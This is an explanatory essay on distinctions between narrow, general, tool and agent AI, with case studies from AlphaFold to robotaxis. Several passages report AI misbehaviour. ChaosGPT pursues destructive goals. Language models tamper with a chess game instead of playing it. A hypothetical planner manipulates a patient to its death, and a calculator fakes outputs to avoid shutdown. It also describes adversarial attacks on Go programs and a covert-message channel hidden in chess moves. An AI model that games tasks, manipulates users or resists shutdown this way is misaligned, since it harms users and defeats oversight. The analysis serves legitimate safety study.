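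"Narrow" has also been used to mean "weak" in Searle's sense. A blog post by The NESS (2024), a sceptics' organization, described large language models such as ChatGPT as "narrow AI, not sentient in a human way". These models can discuss almost any subject, so "narrow" there means what Searle meant by "weak". The same sentence warned that the models could be highly disruptive, so the description wasn't meant as reassurance. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* distinguishes the terms, using AGI for breadth, strong AI for consciousness or a true mind, and artificial superintelligence for abilities beyond the human level. These few texts can't show how common each usage is, but they do show that "narrow AI" is ambiguous unless the speaker explains it.

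### Karnofsky's tool proposal

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made "tool" and "agent" a standard pair in AI safety in May 2012 with *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (Karnofsky, 2012). It explained why GiveWell would not recommend donations to the institute, where Eliezer Yudkowsky worked on "Friendly AI", meaning AI with goals that are safe for humanity. Karnofsky complained that the institute simply assumed any AGI would be an agent.

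Karnofsky started with Google Maps. It considers several routes, scores them by distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one, which the user can follow or ignore. He called this a tool, and set out how its instructions would differ from an agent's:

| Step | Tool | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Calculate which action would maximize some quantity, given the available data | The same |
| 2 | Summarize the calculation for the user | Carry out the action |

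In a modern language-model scaffold, step 2 is where the software either displays the command the model has written or runs it. *Tools versus agents*, a response to Karnofsky, describes an imagined AI that is asked to prevent human suffering and comes up with two plans, one to kill everybody and one to cure all diseases. An agent might carry out the first plan, whereas a tool would list both and its users could choose the cures.

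Karnofsky then argued that practically all existing software can run as a tool, including the chess program Rybka and Watson, which could list its candidate answers with their scores instead of speaking one on television. Since software was also overtaking people in one area after another, he expected that an AGI could run as a tool too, and he saw no reason why it would deceive anyone in that mode. He added, with less confidence, that intelligence seems to involve listing and scoring possible actions before taking any. If so, programmers could leave out the step of acting.

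Karnofsky draws a conclusion about a general program from examples of specialized ones. A general program might still be a tool, but these examples can't show that it would be. He also wrote of a "strong tool-AGI", where "strong" means very able and is unrelated to Searle's use of the word. His claim that it would be a category error to describe a tool as "wanting" something is closer to Searle's question. But a program without wants in Searle's sense can still mislead people if it selects its outputs by their effect on readers.

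Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. If a tool needed more data, it could recommend collecting the data instead of collecting it itself. If its owners wanted it to improve itself, it could run for a set number of rounds and produce a better tool. Some people had told him that developers would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He replied that developers that reckless would also ignore Friendliness theory, so security measures would be needed to stop them.

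That reply did not satisfy commenters on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay. One argued that the technology for a tool-AGI would also be the technology for an agent-AGI, and that demand for agents already existed, an argument that the essayist Gwern Branwen later developed. Another imagined a tool that had a plan for peace on earth and asked its user to press Enter. In that story, the only sound two years later was crickets, apparently because the plan had wiped out humanity.

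### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the following month by asking how each part of Karnofsky's program would work in a system much better than people at solving problems. He began with the search for the best action. A planner can't check every possible plan, so its answer depends on which plans it finds easily as well as how it scores them. Search was hard even for the Rubik's Cube, where researchers took 15 years to prove that some position needs at least 20 moves, and another 15 to write a program that could solve any position in 20 or fewer. To improve on humanity's solutions, a planner would have to do original research and write its own programs.

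Explaining a plan to the user is a separate difficulty. Deep Blue could recommend a pawn move, but its reason would be a tree of billions of possible move sequences. If a planner recommended a DNA sequence whose protein would cure cancer, people might be unable to verify this. The program could score plans partly by how well the user understands them, but it would then also be choosing its explanations for their effect on the user.

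Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a reader to show what could go wrong. A patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the program answers that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, so the prediction comes true and the disease is gone at no cost. This program has the same small action space as Google Maps, because it can only display information. Unlike Google Maps, it chooses what to display for the effect on the patient, like the calculator in the earlier example that learned to use wrong digits to stay switched on. Karnofsky used "tool" to cover both a small action space and a lack of agency in choosing words, and this program has only the small action space.

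Yudkowsky's argument also shifts from one pair of terms to another. He was answering a claim about tools, but the difficulties he raises come from generality and capability. They arise when a planner tackles open-ended problems better than people can, and they barely affect a route planner. His argument doesn't show that a powerful tool must turn into an agent. In a comment under Karnofsky's essay, he rejected the slogan that any sufficiently advanced tool is indistinguishable from an agent, and he did not completely deny that a tool might be safer. He claimed that building a safe tool would take much the same expertise as building a safe agent.

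He also disputed Karnofsky's picture of ordinary software. Computers reallocate memory and cars apply stability control without waiting for the user's approval. People notice the programs that do wait because those are the ones they deal with directly.

Much of the exchange that followed was about whether people could understand a powerful system's recommendations well enough to judge them. Karnofsky pointed out that developers had often built good interfaces for software that doesn't think as people do. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was too simple to show what explaining a powerful system would be like. He said that even the winning entry in Netflix's competition for predicting film ratings blended 107 algorithms, and that its predictions would be considerably harder to explain. Karnofsky suspected that its developers had good ways of seeing why it made its recommendations.

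Neither of them had a test that could settle this. Researchers could plant bad recommendations among a system's good ones and count how many of them users caught. But a reassuring result for driving directions would be little evidence that users would catch bad recommendations about cancer drugs, because a patient usually can't recognize a bad molecule the way a driver can recognize a bad route.

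### Bostrom's four types

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) divides advanced AI systems into oracles, genies, sovereigns and tools. The last column of the table shows how each might respond to a city that wants less traffic.

| Type | What it does | Response to the city |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions | Names the road changes that would work best |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next one | Retimes the traffic lights and stops |
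| Sovereign | Pursues broad, long-term goals without waiting for commands | Manages the roads indefinitely |
| Tool | Does a job without pursuing goals of its own | Calculates travel times for each plan the city enters |

Oracles and tools can both leave all the acting to people, but an oracle may be an agent whose goal is to give good answers. Karnofsky had insisted on this distinction because the institute's writing on oracles described an agent trapped in a box. Genies and sovereigns both act, and they differ mainly in autonomy. Bostrom thought even this difference was smaller than it looks, since somebody could give a genie a very broad command.

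None of the four types has to be general. Bostrom counts a pocket calculator as a narrow oracle for arithmetic, although the oracles that concern him are general and superintelligent. Eric Drexler later proposed AI services that would cover a wide range of tasks with many specialized systems instead of one general agent.

Bostrom also warned that a tool could come up with a solution nobody intended. He described an experiment in which researchers used an evolutionary search to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. The search repeatedly varied designs and kept the best, and the successful circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that picked up signals from nearby computers. The search had one task and no mind, and it could only rearrange components on a board, so it was narrow, "weak" and a tool. The result was harmless, but the researchers had to examine the circuit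 closely to find out what it did.

### Three versions of one reassurance

Suppose a hospital tells its patients not to worry about the AI that reads their chest scans, because it is "only a specialized tool". The hospital could mean that the AI is weak, that it does only a narrow range of tasks, or that it is not an agent.

Under Searle's distinction between weak and strong AI, the statement becomes "The system has no mind, so it doesn't understand your scan." Testing the system's answers couldn't establish this, because Searle's Chinese room would pass the same tests. The hospital would need a theory of what produces understanding, and evidence about whether the system meets the theory's conditions. Patients have little reason to care whether the system has a mind, since a system without one could read scans better than any radiologist.

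When the distinction is between narrow and general, the claim is that the system can read chest scans and do nothing else. Evaluators could check this by giving it other tasks and finding out how its developers built it. If they started with a general language model and instructed it to discuss only scans, it would still have broad abilities, and the hospital would need evidence that the restriction holds when users try to get around it.

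With Karnofsky's pair, the sentence becomes "The system shows its findings to a radiologist, who decides what to do." The hospital could support this with a list of the system's permissions and a log of what happens before anyone approves a finding. If the system can reorder the waiting list by itself, the claim is false. The hospital should also record how often radiologists overrule the system and how long they spend on each case, because a radiologist who approves all the findings in two seconds each is barely reviewing them. Training matters too, because if the developers rewarded the system when radiologists accepted its findings, instead of when the findings were correct, it may have learned to write persuasive reports.

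Patients probably care most about whether the system reads scans correctly, and none of the three versions addresses that. To find out, the hospital would need to compare the system's error rates with its radiologists' error rates on patients like its own.

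## Existing systems that have some of the properties but not others

Real systems already cover most of the combinations of generality, capability and agency. DeepMind's AlphaFold and AlphaZero each outperformed the best earlier programs at a specialized kind of problem. But AlphaZero is closer to an agent, because it searches for moves that will win a game, whereas AlphaFold only predicts the shape of a molecule.

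### AlphaFold

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which largely determines what the protein does. Measuring one shape in a laboratory can take months or years. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes a program that predicts the shape from the protein's amino acid sequence and related sequences from other proteins. The program gives a position for every atom heavier than hydrogen and estimates how reliable each part of the prediction is.

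If two positions in the chain tend to mutate together across the related sequences, they are probably close to each other in the folded protein. The first part of AlphaFold's network uses such patterns to build a table of relationships between pairs of amino acids. The second part starts with every amino acid at the same point and moves them all into place. The whole network then runs again on its own output to refine it. The developers trained it mainly on a public archive of protein structures measured in laboratories, adjusting the weights to bring each predicted structure closer to the measured one.

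AlphaFold's main test was CASP, a contest in which teams predict structures that laboratories have measured but not yet published. After laying a predicted structure over the measured one, the assessors can calculate an error:

RMSD = √((1/n) Σ dᵢ²)

Here dᵢ is the distance between the predicted and measured positions of amino acid i, and n is the number of amino acids compared, excluding the worst-fitting 5%. In 2020 AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, against 2.8 for the next best method. A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. AlphaFold also did well outside the contest, with a median error of 1.46 ångströms on 3,144 protein chains added to the archive after AlphaFold's training data ended.

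By the 2024 CASP contest, predictions of single protein structures had almost stopped improving. Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues (2025), in *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, think this is because most of them already match the measurements as closely as experimental error allows. *CASP16 Protein Monomer Structure Prediction Assessment* found no protein whose overall fold the entrants got wrong. But accuracy was much lower outside that task. Nearly all predictions for RNA were poor unless scientists already knew a similar structure, and machine learning did no better than older methods. Kryshtafovych and colleagues mainly attribute this to the small number of known RNA structures to train on.

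AlphaFold is very capable at a small range of tasks. That range grew with AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version, which also predicts how proteins interact with DNA, RNA and possible drugs. In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs, a drug company that grew out of DeepMind, reported more than doubling AlphaFold 3's accuracy on a difficult test of how proteins bind small molecules. DeepMind has broken up the AlphaFold team. Randolph, in *Why Google DeepMind broke up the AlphaFold team*, reports that the team had largely met the benchmark the company chose, though researchers still struggle to predict how proteins switch between shapes.

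AlphaFold has essentially no agency. It doesn't compare the consequences of giving different answers, although its repeated refinement may look like deliberation. A person could still misuse its predictions, and biological design models, which propose new molecules, pose a more direct risk of misuse.

### Weather models

ECMWF, the European weather forecasting centre, has run a machine-learned model called AIFS alongside its physics-based model since 2025. AIFS is more general than AlphaFold in that it predicts many quantities, including temperature, wind, rain and soil moisture, but these are all parts of one forecasting task.

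*An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (Moldovan, Pinnington and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that takes in the state of the atmosphere now and six hours ago, and predicts the state six hours from now. AIFS then uses that prediction as the latest state and predicts another six hours, so a ten-day forecast takes 40 steps and about two and a half minutes on a single chip. ECMWF trained the model on a reconstruction of the world's weather from 1979 to 2022, and then trained it to forecast up to three days ahead by feeding its own predictions back in.

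These models now produce some of the best weather forecasts in the world. ECMWF (2025) reported that a version of AIFS that produces 51 slightly different forecasts beat leading physics-based models on many measures, by up to 20%. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports errors in wave height about 10% smaller than the physics-based model's. Google DeepMind's *WeatherNext* (2026) reports that the company's cyclone model makes three-day forecasts as accurate as the two-day forecasts of earlier models.

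The size of an improvement can depend heavily on the data used to measure it. Google's *Introducing WeatherNext 3, our most advanced and accurate global weather AI model* (2026) reports rainfall scores up to 60% better when checked against a satellite dataset, but 10% better when checked against rain gauges. The model was trained on that satellite dataset, so the rain-gauge figure is probably the better guide to how much a farmer would benefit.

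Accuracy also drops when conditions differ from those in training. When ECMWF changed how it prepares the starting data, the first version of AIFS had surface temperature errors up to 20% larger, and ECMWF had to train the next version on the new data. *Evaluation of medium range machine learning models for sub-seasonal prediction* (2026) tested two other models, GraphCast and FourCastNetV2, on forecasts three and four weeks ahead, further than their developers had intended. Both did worse than the average of several runs of a physics-based model that also simulates the ocean.

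A system can work through many steps without being an agent. The weather model AIFS takes 40 steps to forecast ten days, but none of them changes the weather, and it doesn't choose any of them for its effects. Weather models trained to minimize squared error also tend to blur their longer forecasts, because a forecast that puts a storm in the wrong place is penalized twice, once where the storm was and once where the forecast put it. Training produces this blurring, which can look like strategic hedging, but the model doesn't weigh the penalty each time it makes a forecast.

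### AlphaZero

AlphaZero is as specialized as AlphaFold, but it pursues a goal. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how AlphaZero learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, by playing against itself. AlphaZero had the rules of each game but no examples of human play, and it started with random moves.

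AlphaZero's neural network takes in a position and outputs a probability for each possible move (p) and an estimate of the expected result (v), from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. Before each move, AlphaZero simulates many continuations of the game. The simulations favour moves that have a high p, have led to good positions so far and have rarely been tried. AlphaZero then chooses a move based on how often the simulations picked each one.

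After a game, training adjusts the network to reduce

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared difference between the actual result z and the network's estimate v. If the network had estimated 0.2 and AlphaZero won (z = 1), this term would be 0.8², or 0.64. The second term pushes the network's move probabilities towards π, the probabilities that the search produced. The third discourages large weights θ, and c sets how strongly. The search improves on the network's move probabilities, and training the network to match the improved ones makes the next search better.

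AlphaZero overtook Stockfish at chess after four hours of training on thousands of specialized chips. It then won 28 games of a 100-game match and drew the other 72. It also beat the champion shogi program, Elmo, winning 90 games, losing eight and drawing two. Stockfish examined about 70 million positions a second and AlphaZero only 80,000, so AlphaZero's advantage came from choosing better positions to examine. The match settings, such as one minute for every move, may have affected the margin.

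The word "general" in the paper's title describes the training algorithm. Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each game, and *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained for chess cannot play Go well. Each trained player is therefore narrow, even though the training method is fairly general.

AlphaZero has a lot of agency within its game because it picks moves by comparing where they lead. Like Stockfish, it can act only by making legal moves.

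### Strong Go programs that lose to weak players

KataGo, an open-source Go program trained in much the same way as AlphaZero, is far stronger than the best human players. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent specifically to beat it (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). The opponent played many games against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves, so it learned to exploit KataGo's mistakes instead of copying its style.

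A program trained specifically to beat the Go program KataGo won more than 97% of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings. Its training took less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to lose a large group of stones arranged in a ring. The program is otherwise a poor Go player and loses to human amateurs. Human experts also learned the method and used it to beat several superhuman programs without computer assistance.

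*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences against the trick. The first was to have KataGo practise on examples of it, but a newly trained opponent still won 56% of games against the strongest resulting version, even when that version searched very deeply. The second was to put KataGo through nine rounds of attack and defence, after which a new opponent, trained with less than 5% as much computation, beat it in 81% of games. The third was to build a Go program on a different type of neural network, which fell to the same kind of trick. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, since a program that only plays itself may never explore positions that its own style avoids.

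These results separate a program's average performance from its worst. If P(o) is the chance of meeting opponent o and w(o) is the program's win rate against them, then

average = Σ P(o) · w(o), and worst case = the smallest w(o)

Suppose a program wins 99.9% of games against ordinary opponents and 3% against a specially trained one. If one opponent in 1,000 is the specially trained one, the program's average win rate is still about 99.8%. But someone who wants to beat it can make sure it faces its worst case, where it wins only 3% of games.

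KataGo failed because it misjudged a kind of position that amateurs learn to handle easily. It remained goal-directed, playing to win throughout. A company using a specialized system that others have a reason to defeat, such as a fraud detector, would therefore need to know how the system performs against a determined attacker as well as its average score.

### AutoGPT and ChaosGPT

The game developer Toran Bruce Richards released AutoGPT in March 2023, and it soon became one of the most popular projects on GitHub. AutoGPT is software built around OpenAI's GPT-4. The user writes a short list of goals, and GPT-4 plans and issues its own commands, such as searching the web, saving a file or running code. By default the user approves each command, but a "continuous mode" removes that check.

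AutoGPT was a scaffold that let GPT-4 act on a goal over many steps. OpenAI had trained GPT-4 to predict text and then to follow instructions, but nobody trained the combined system. It worked badly, often repeating the same searches, losing track of what it had already done or drifting into side tasks until the user gave up.

An agent that rarely makes mistakes on single steps can still fail at most long tasks. If a task takes 50 steps, and an agent gets each one right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it finishes about 8% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it would finish about 95% of the time. GPT-4 could therefore do well in a chat window but poorly when the same kind of work took many steps. *GAIA* (Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues, 2023) tested this sort of work with questions that required browsing, reading files and combining several facts. People answered 92% correctly,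 and GPT-4 answered 15%, even though the testers chose its tools for it.

In April 2023, an anonymous user set up ChaosGPT, a version of AutoGPT running in continuous mode. The user described it as a destructive and power-hungry AI and gave it five goals: destroy humanity, establish global dominance, cause chaos and destruction, control humanity through manipulation, and attain immortality. It searched the web for the most destructive weapons, found the Soviet Union's Tsar Bomba, the largest nuclear bomb ever tested, and saved some notes. It tried to get another AI model to research weapons, but that model refused. ChaosGPT then posted threats on Twitter, where it gained thousands of followers before the platform suspended its account.

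ChaosGPT was harmless because it was incompetent. It had a goal, nobody approved its actions, and it could reach much more of the world than a chess program can. People who laughed at it were right about the system in front of them, but it would be a mistake to conclude that an AI with a terrible goal is always a joke. Running the same five lines of instructions on a much better model would change the capability and leave the goal as it was. (A better model might also refuse, which is a matter of its training.)

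### Robot vacuums and thermostats

Some robot vacuums pursue a goal with very little capability. The first Roomba, from 2002, mostly moved in spirals, followed walls and changed direction when it bumped into things. Many later models use a laser or camera to map the home, plan a route that covers the floor and return to the charger before the battery runs out. If somebody shuts a door, the planning software looks for another route. Both kinds use sensors and motors and leave the floor fairly clean, but only the models that plan choose their movements by what they will achieve.

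Neither kind of robot vacuum is very capable. They get stuck on cables, usually can't manage stairs, and take much longer than a person with an ordinary vacuum cleaner. Even those that plan have a rather odd goal, since many aim to cover the map whether or not the floor is dirty.

A thermostat is a weaker example still, because it switches the heating on or off without any estimate of the effect.

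### The leading models of late 2026

In 2023, almost no system was general, highly capable and able to pursue goals over many steps. The best chatbots were general and, for some tasks, capable, but attempts to turn them into agents, such as AutoGPT, typically struggled with tasks that took many steps. The leading models of late 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, have all three properties when run in a scaffold.

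Like GPT-4, newer language models learn to predict text and follow instructions, but developers also train them extensively to complete tasks. When run as agents, they often finish programming tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The research organization METR tracks this length as a "time horizon".

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a testing firm, combines nine evaluations covering office work, coding, science and general knowledge. In November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65, and Meta's Muse Wonder scored 44. The firm has a separate index for coding agents, which compares execution settings as well as models, because the same model can do better or worse in a different scaffold.

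Language models are clearly more general than game-playing programs. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* notes that it made no sense to ask AlphaGo to do anything but play Go. It also reports that a single dimension accounted for about half of the variation in language models' scores across many benchmarks. A much weaker second dimension mostly separated models good at agent tasks from those good at vision and mathematics.

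High scores don't make these models reliable either. One part of the Artificial Analysis index measures how often a model guesses when it can't answer a factual question correctly. In autumn 2026 the rate was 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra but 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, an older and lower-ranked Google model.

### Where each system belongs

| System | Input and output | Generality | Capability | Agency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
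| AlphaFold 2 | Amino acid sequences in, protein structure out | Low | Very high for single proteins | None |
| AIFS | Current weather in, forecast out | Low | Very high up to about two weeks | None |
| AlphaZero (one game) | Position in, move out | Low | Superhuman | High |
| KataGo | Position in, move out | Low | Superhuman, with serious blind spots | High |
| GPT-4 in AutoGPT | Goals and results in, commands out | High | Low on long tasks | Moderate |
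| Planning robot vacuum | Sensor readings in, movement out | Low | Low | Moderate |
| Thermostat | Temperature in, on/off signal out | Low | Low | Disputed |
| Leading 2026 model in a scaffold | Instructions, files and results in, commands and finished work out | High | High | High |

In 1979 the computer scientist John McCarthy wrote that even thermostats could be said to have beliefs. The philosopher John Searle objected that a theory of mind ought to distinguish people from thermostats. Daniel Dennett, also a philosopher, took a more practical approach, arguing that talk of beliefs and goals is justified when it helps predict what something will do. By that standard, a chess program has a goal. Nobody can follow its calculations by hand, but anyone who assumes it wants to win can predict that it will take an undefended queen. Assuming that a thermostat wants a warm room adds little to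 knowing that it turns on the heating below 19 degrees.

A chess program's opponent faces the same moves whether the goal belongs to the program or to its programmers, though the distinction may matter for questions about minds or blame.

AlphaZero's entry depends on its search. KataGo's network can play without search, by choosing the move it rates most likely, and it still competes with top professionals. It is harder to say whether that version is an agent. Training selected its habits because they led to wins, but training also selected the blurring in weather forecasts, and the network alone doesn't compare possible futures before it moves. One test is to reverse the goal. If a programmer set the full system to prefer losing positions, a long enough search would start finding ways to lose, whereas the network alone would keep playing the good moves it had learned until somebody retrained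 it. On that test the full system has more agency, although both may play excellent Go.

ChaosGPT is a disputable example for a different reason. GPT-4 was trained on many stories about evil machines, so it may have been playing a character more than trying to destroy anyone. It announced its plan on Twitter, which is more typical of a film villain than of a system that is serious about succeeding. But a serious, incompetent agent might also have done so, and ChaosGPT was too incompetent for its behaviour to settle the question.

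## Whether a narrow agent is safe because of its domain or its actions

Stockfish and AlphaZero are superhuman at chess but harmless, mainly because their action space is limited to legal moves, which have no effect outside the game. Their domain is also limited, because they have learned only chess. People often conclude from such programs that an agent is safe as long as it is narrow, but a limited domain gives a different and weaker sort of protection, which matters most if somebody later connects the program to something else.

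### States, actions, transitions and reward

Researchers usually describe an agent's task as a Markov decision process, which has four parts.

| Part | Chess program | Self-driving car |
|---|---|---|
| States (s) | Positions on the board | Location, speed, road layout, nearby vehicles and people |
| Actions (a) | Legal moves | Steering, accelerating, braking |
| Transitions T(s′ \| s, a) | The new position after the move and the opponent's reply | Where the car and the traffic around it go next |
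| Reward (R) | 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss | Progress towards the destination, minus penalties for danger and discomfort |

T(s′ | s, a) is the probability that state s′ follows if the agent takes action a in state s. The agent looks for the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) = Σ T(s′ | s, a) · [R(s′) + V(s′)]

where V(s′) is the total reward it can expect to collect after reaching s′.

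The states leave out most of the world. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) describes the world of chess engines as "reduced" and "abstracted", and even a self-driving car's states omit a great deal. Let u stand for everything the states leave out. The harm that an action can be expected to do is then

H(s, u, a) = Σ P(s′, u′ | s, u, a) · h(s′, u′)

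where P describes how the world really behaves and h measures how bad each outcome is. The agent's choice depends on Q, which doesn't contain u, while the harm may depend on u a great deal.

Suppose a warehouse robot can reach a shelf by a 60-second route or a 61-second route, and a painter is kneeling on the shorter one. If the robot's map includes shelves but not people, and it has no sensors that can detect them, it will take the shorter route and hit the painter. Neither its narrow domain nor its lack of ill will prevents this, whereas a robot made of foam could take the same route safely.

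If every available action can do only negligible harm, the agent is harmless whatever it knows or is trying to do. The number of actions is a poor guide to how much harm an agent can do. A chess player has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and none of them is dangerous, whereas a driver can kill someone with little more than a steering wheel and two pedals.

### Winning at chess by other means

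A chess player who wants to win could play better moves, but could also alter the position when nobody is looking or tamper with the clock. A program that can only submit legal moves cannot cheat in these ways, because separate software checks each move and updates the board. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, reported in 2025 that language models with access to the computer running a chess game sometimes altered the game instead of winning by playing.

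Giving Stockfish the same access would change nothing, so the access alone was not to blame. Stockfish writes its moves as short strings such as "e2e4". If somebody sent those strings to a command line, the computer would return an error each time, and Stockfish would keep producing moves. The language models could use the command line because they had learned about files and commands as well as chess.

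A physical body can make a narrow agent dangerous even if its domain stays the same. In July 2022, a chess-playing robot at a tournament in Moscow grabbed a seven-year-old boy's finger and broke it. Chess officials said the boy had made his move before the robot had finished its own. The robot had the same domain as chess software, but its action space also included closing a metal gripper on whatever was in the way.

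The reverse change is to take a system that has learned about almost everything and let it only choose legal chess moves. It could try to demoralize its opponent. It could even send a message to somebody who knew the code. Picking one of about 30 legal moves conveys roughly 5 bits of information, so a 40-move game could carry around 25 characters. But the system would probably lose the game by choosing its moves this way, and the person who read the message would have to do the damage.

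| | Actions with slight effects | Actions with serious effects |
|---|---|---|
| Limited domain | Stockfish choosing legal moves | A trading program placing orders in a live market |
| Broad domain | A language model that can only choose legal chess moves | A language model with a command line on a company's servers |

Trading programs are the best-documented example of software that has serious effects despite its limited domain. According to the CFTC, the US futures regulator, traders set the targets in advance and the programs often run without human intervention.

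### The Flash Crash

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and largely recovered within about half an hour. The Dow Jones index fell nearly 1,000 points, briefly wiping out $1 trillion in market value, according to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010). The CFTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates the stock market, investigated together, and MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) summarizes their findings.

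At 2:32 pm a mutual fund company started selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts worth about $4.1 billion. E-Minis are futures that follow the S&P 500 share index. The company's program aimed to sell at 9% of the trading volume over the previous minute, "without regard to price or time". High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them to one another. In one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold.

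All this trading raised the volume, so the program sold faster. Its rule was to sell 900 contracts a minute if there were 10,000 trades in a minute, and 4,500 if there were 50,000, even if traders were only passing the same contracts among themselves. The price of the E-Mini fell by more than 5% in four and a half minutes. The futures exchange's automatic safeguard then stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds, after which the price steadied and began to climb. But many of the firms that normally stand ready to buy and sell individual shares had pulled out, and some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

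The same company had made a sale at least as large within the previous year. That time it combined manual trading with programs that took account of price and time as well as volume, and it needed more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. On 6 May it sold 75,000 in 20 minutes. Traders were already nervous about European debt that day, so the comparison isn't perfect, but it suggests that the program with narrower inputs was more dangerous.

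Accounts differ on how much the selling program contributed to the crash. CME Group (2010), which runs the futures exchange, replied that its markets had functioned properly and that the sale was genuine hedging. CFTC commissioner Bart Chilton (2010) wrote in *Crash Cart* that there was no single culprit. In 2015 US prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the E-Mini market, including on the day of the crash, by placing large automated orders he meant to cancel. He pleaded guilty the following year. The selling program was probably one of several causes, but none of these accounts depends on any of the software being intelligent.

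### Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million because of a fault in its order router, the software that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces the fault back nine years.

In 2003 Knight stopped using the router's Power Peg feature but left its code in place. Power Peg relied on a counter that tracked the shares already bought or sold and stopped the router once it had filled the customer's order. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked. In July 2012 it installed new code that reused Power Peg's on-switch for a different purpose, but a technician forgot to copy the new code to one of the eight servers.

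When the market opened on 1 August, 212 customer orders reached that server and switched Power Peg back on. Without the counter, it kept sending orders. In 45 minutes Knight made 4 million trades in 154 stocks and ended up with billions of dollars of shares it didn't want. The prices of 37 of those stocks moved by more than 10%. Knight's staff tried to fix the problem by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

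Knight's shares lost three-quarters of their value in two days, according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital will pay $12M for trading glitch* (2013), and the company later merged with a rival that had helped rescue it. The $12 million penalty settled the SEC's first case under its rule on controlling access to markets (SEC, 2013).

Neither the router nor the fund's selling program had agency, since both followed fixed rules without comparing the consequences of different actions. AISafety.info's *How might things go wrong even without an agentic AI?* attributes failures like the Flash Crash mostly to people not anticipating decisions that software makes too quickly for them to react. This explanation fits the Flash Crash better than it fits Knight, whose staff had 45 minutes to react. Knight's systems had also sent 97 automatic emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market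 opened, but nobody acted on them.

### Robotaxis

Robotaxis are a better test of whether narrow agents are safe because they plan. They compare possible paths and choose one based partly on what they predict will happen if they take it.

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then pulled over, dragging her about 20 feet. Cruise said in its recall notice that the software had misclassified the crash as a side impact, after which it was designed to move the car out of traffic. Moving out of traffic after a crash is usually sensible, but the software hadn't registered that there was a person under the car.

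California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, saying the company had misrepresented the safety of its technology. Cruise later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road-safety regulator, NHTSA, for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false one. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

Waymo has a much better record. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, compared Waymo's cars with human drivers in the same places. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 64 crashes serious enough to report to the police in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. The rate for human drivers was 4.06, according to Smart Cities Dive. Waymo's advantage ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 35% fewer in San Francisco, except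 in Austin, where its rate was 4% higher but the sample was small.

Waymo's own comparison covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. Its cars were in 0.71 injury crashes per million miles, compared with an estimated 3.91 for human drivers. Waymo had raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people don't report to the police. Without this adjustment, the human figure would be roughly 2.7, and Waymo's rate would still be about 73% lower. Loupia (2026) reported in *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* that the total had reached 271 million miles by September 2026. The insurers' institute warned that patchy US data makes such comparisons difficult, according to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026).

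Waymo's cars are narrow agents. They drive only on urban roads that the company has mapped in advance (Quartz, 2026). They are safe because they drive well, which is a matter of capability, and keeping to familiar roads helps them do that. Being narrow can't be what makes them safe, because a narrow agent that drives a car can still kill people.

They also have specific weaknesses that an average can hide. Waymo cars in Atlanta and Austin drove past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing. The company changed its software, but most of the reported incidents happened after the change, so NHTSA opened an inquiry in November 2026 into whether it had worked. Waymo's recall filing had reported no collisions, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

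### Whether a limited domain also protects

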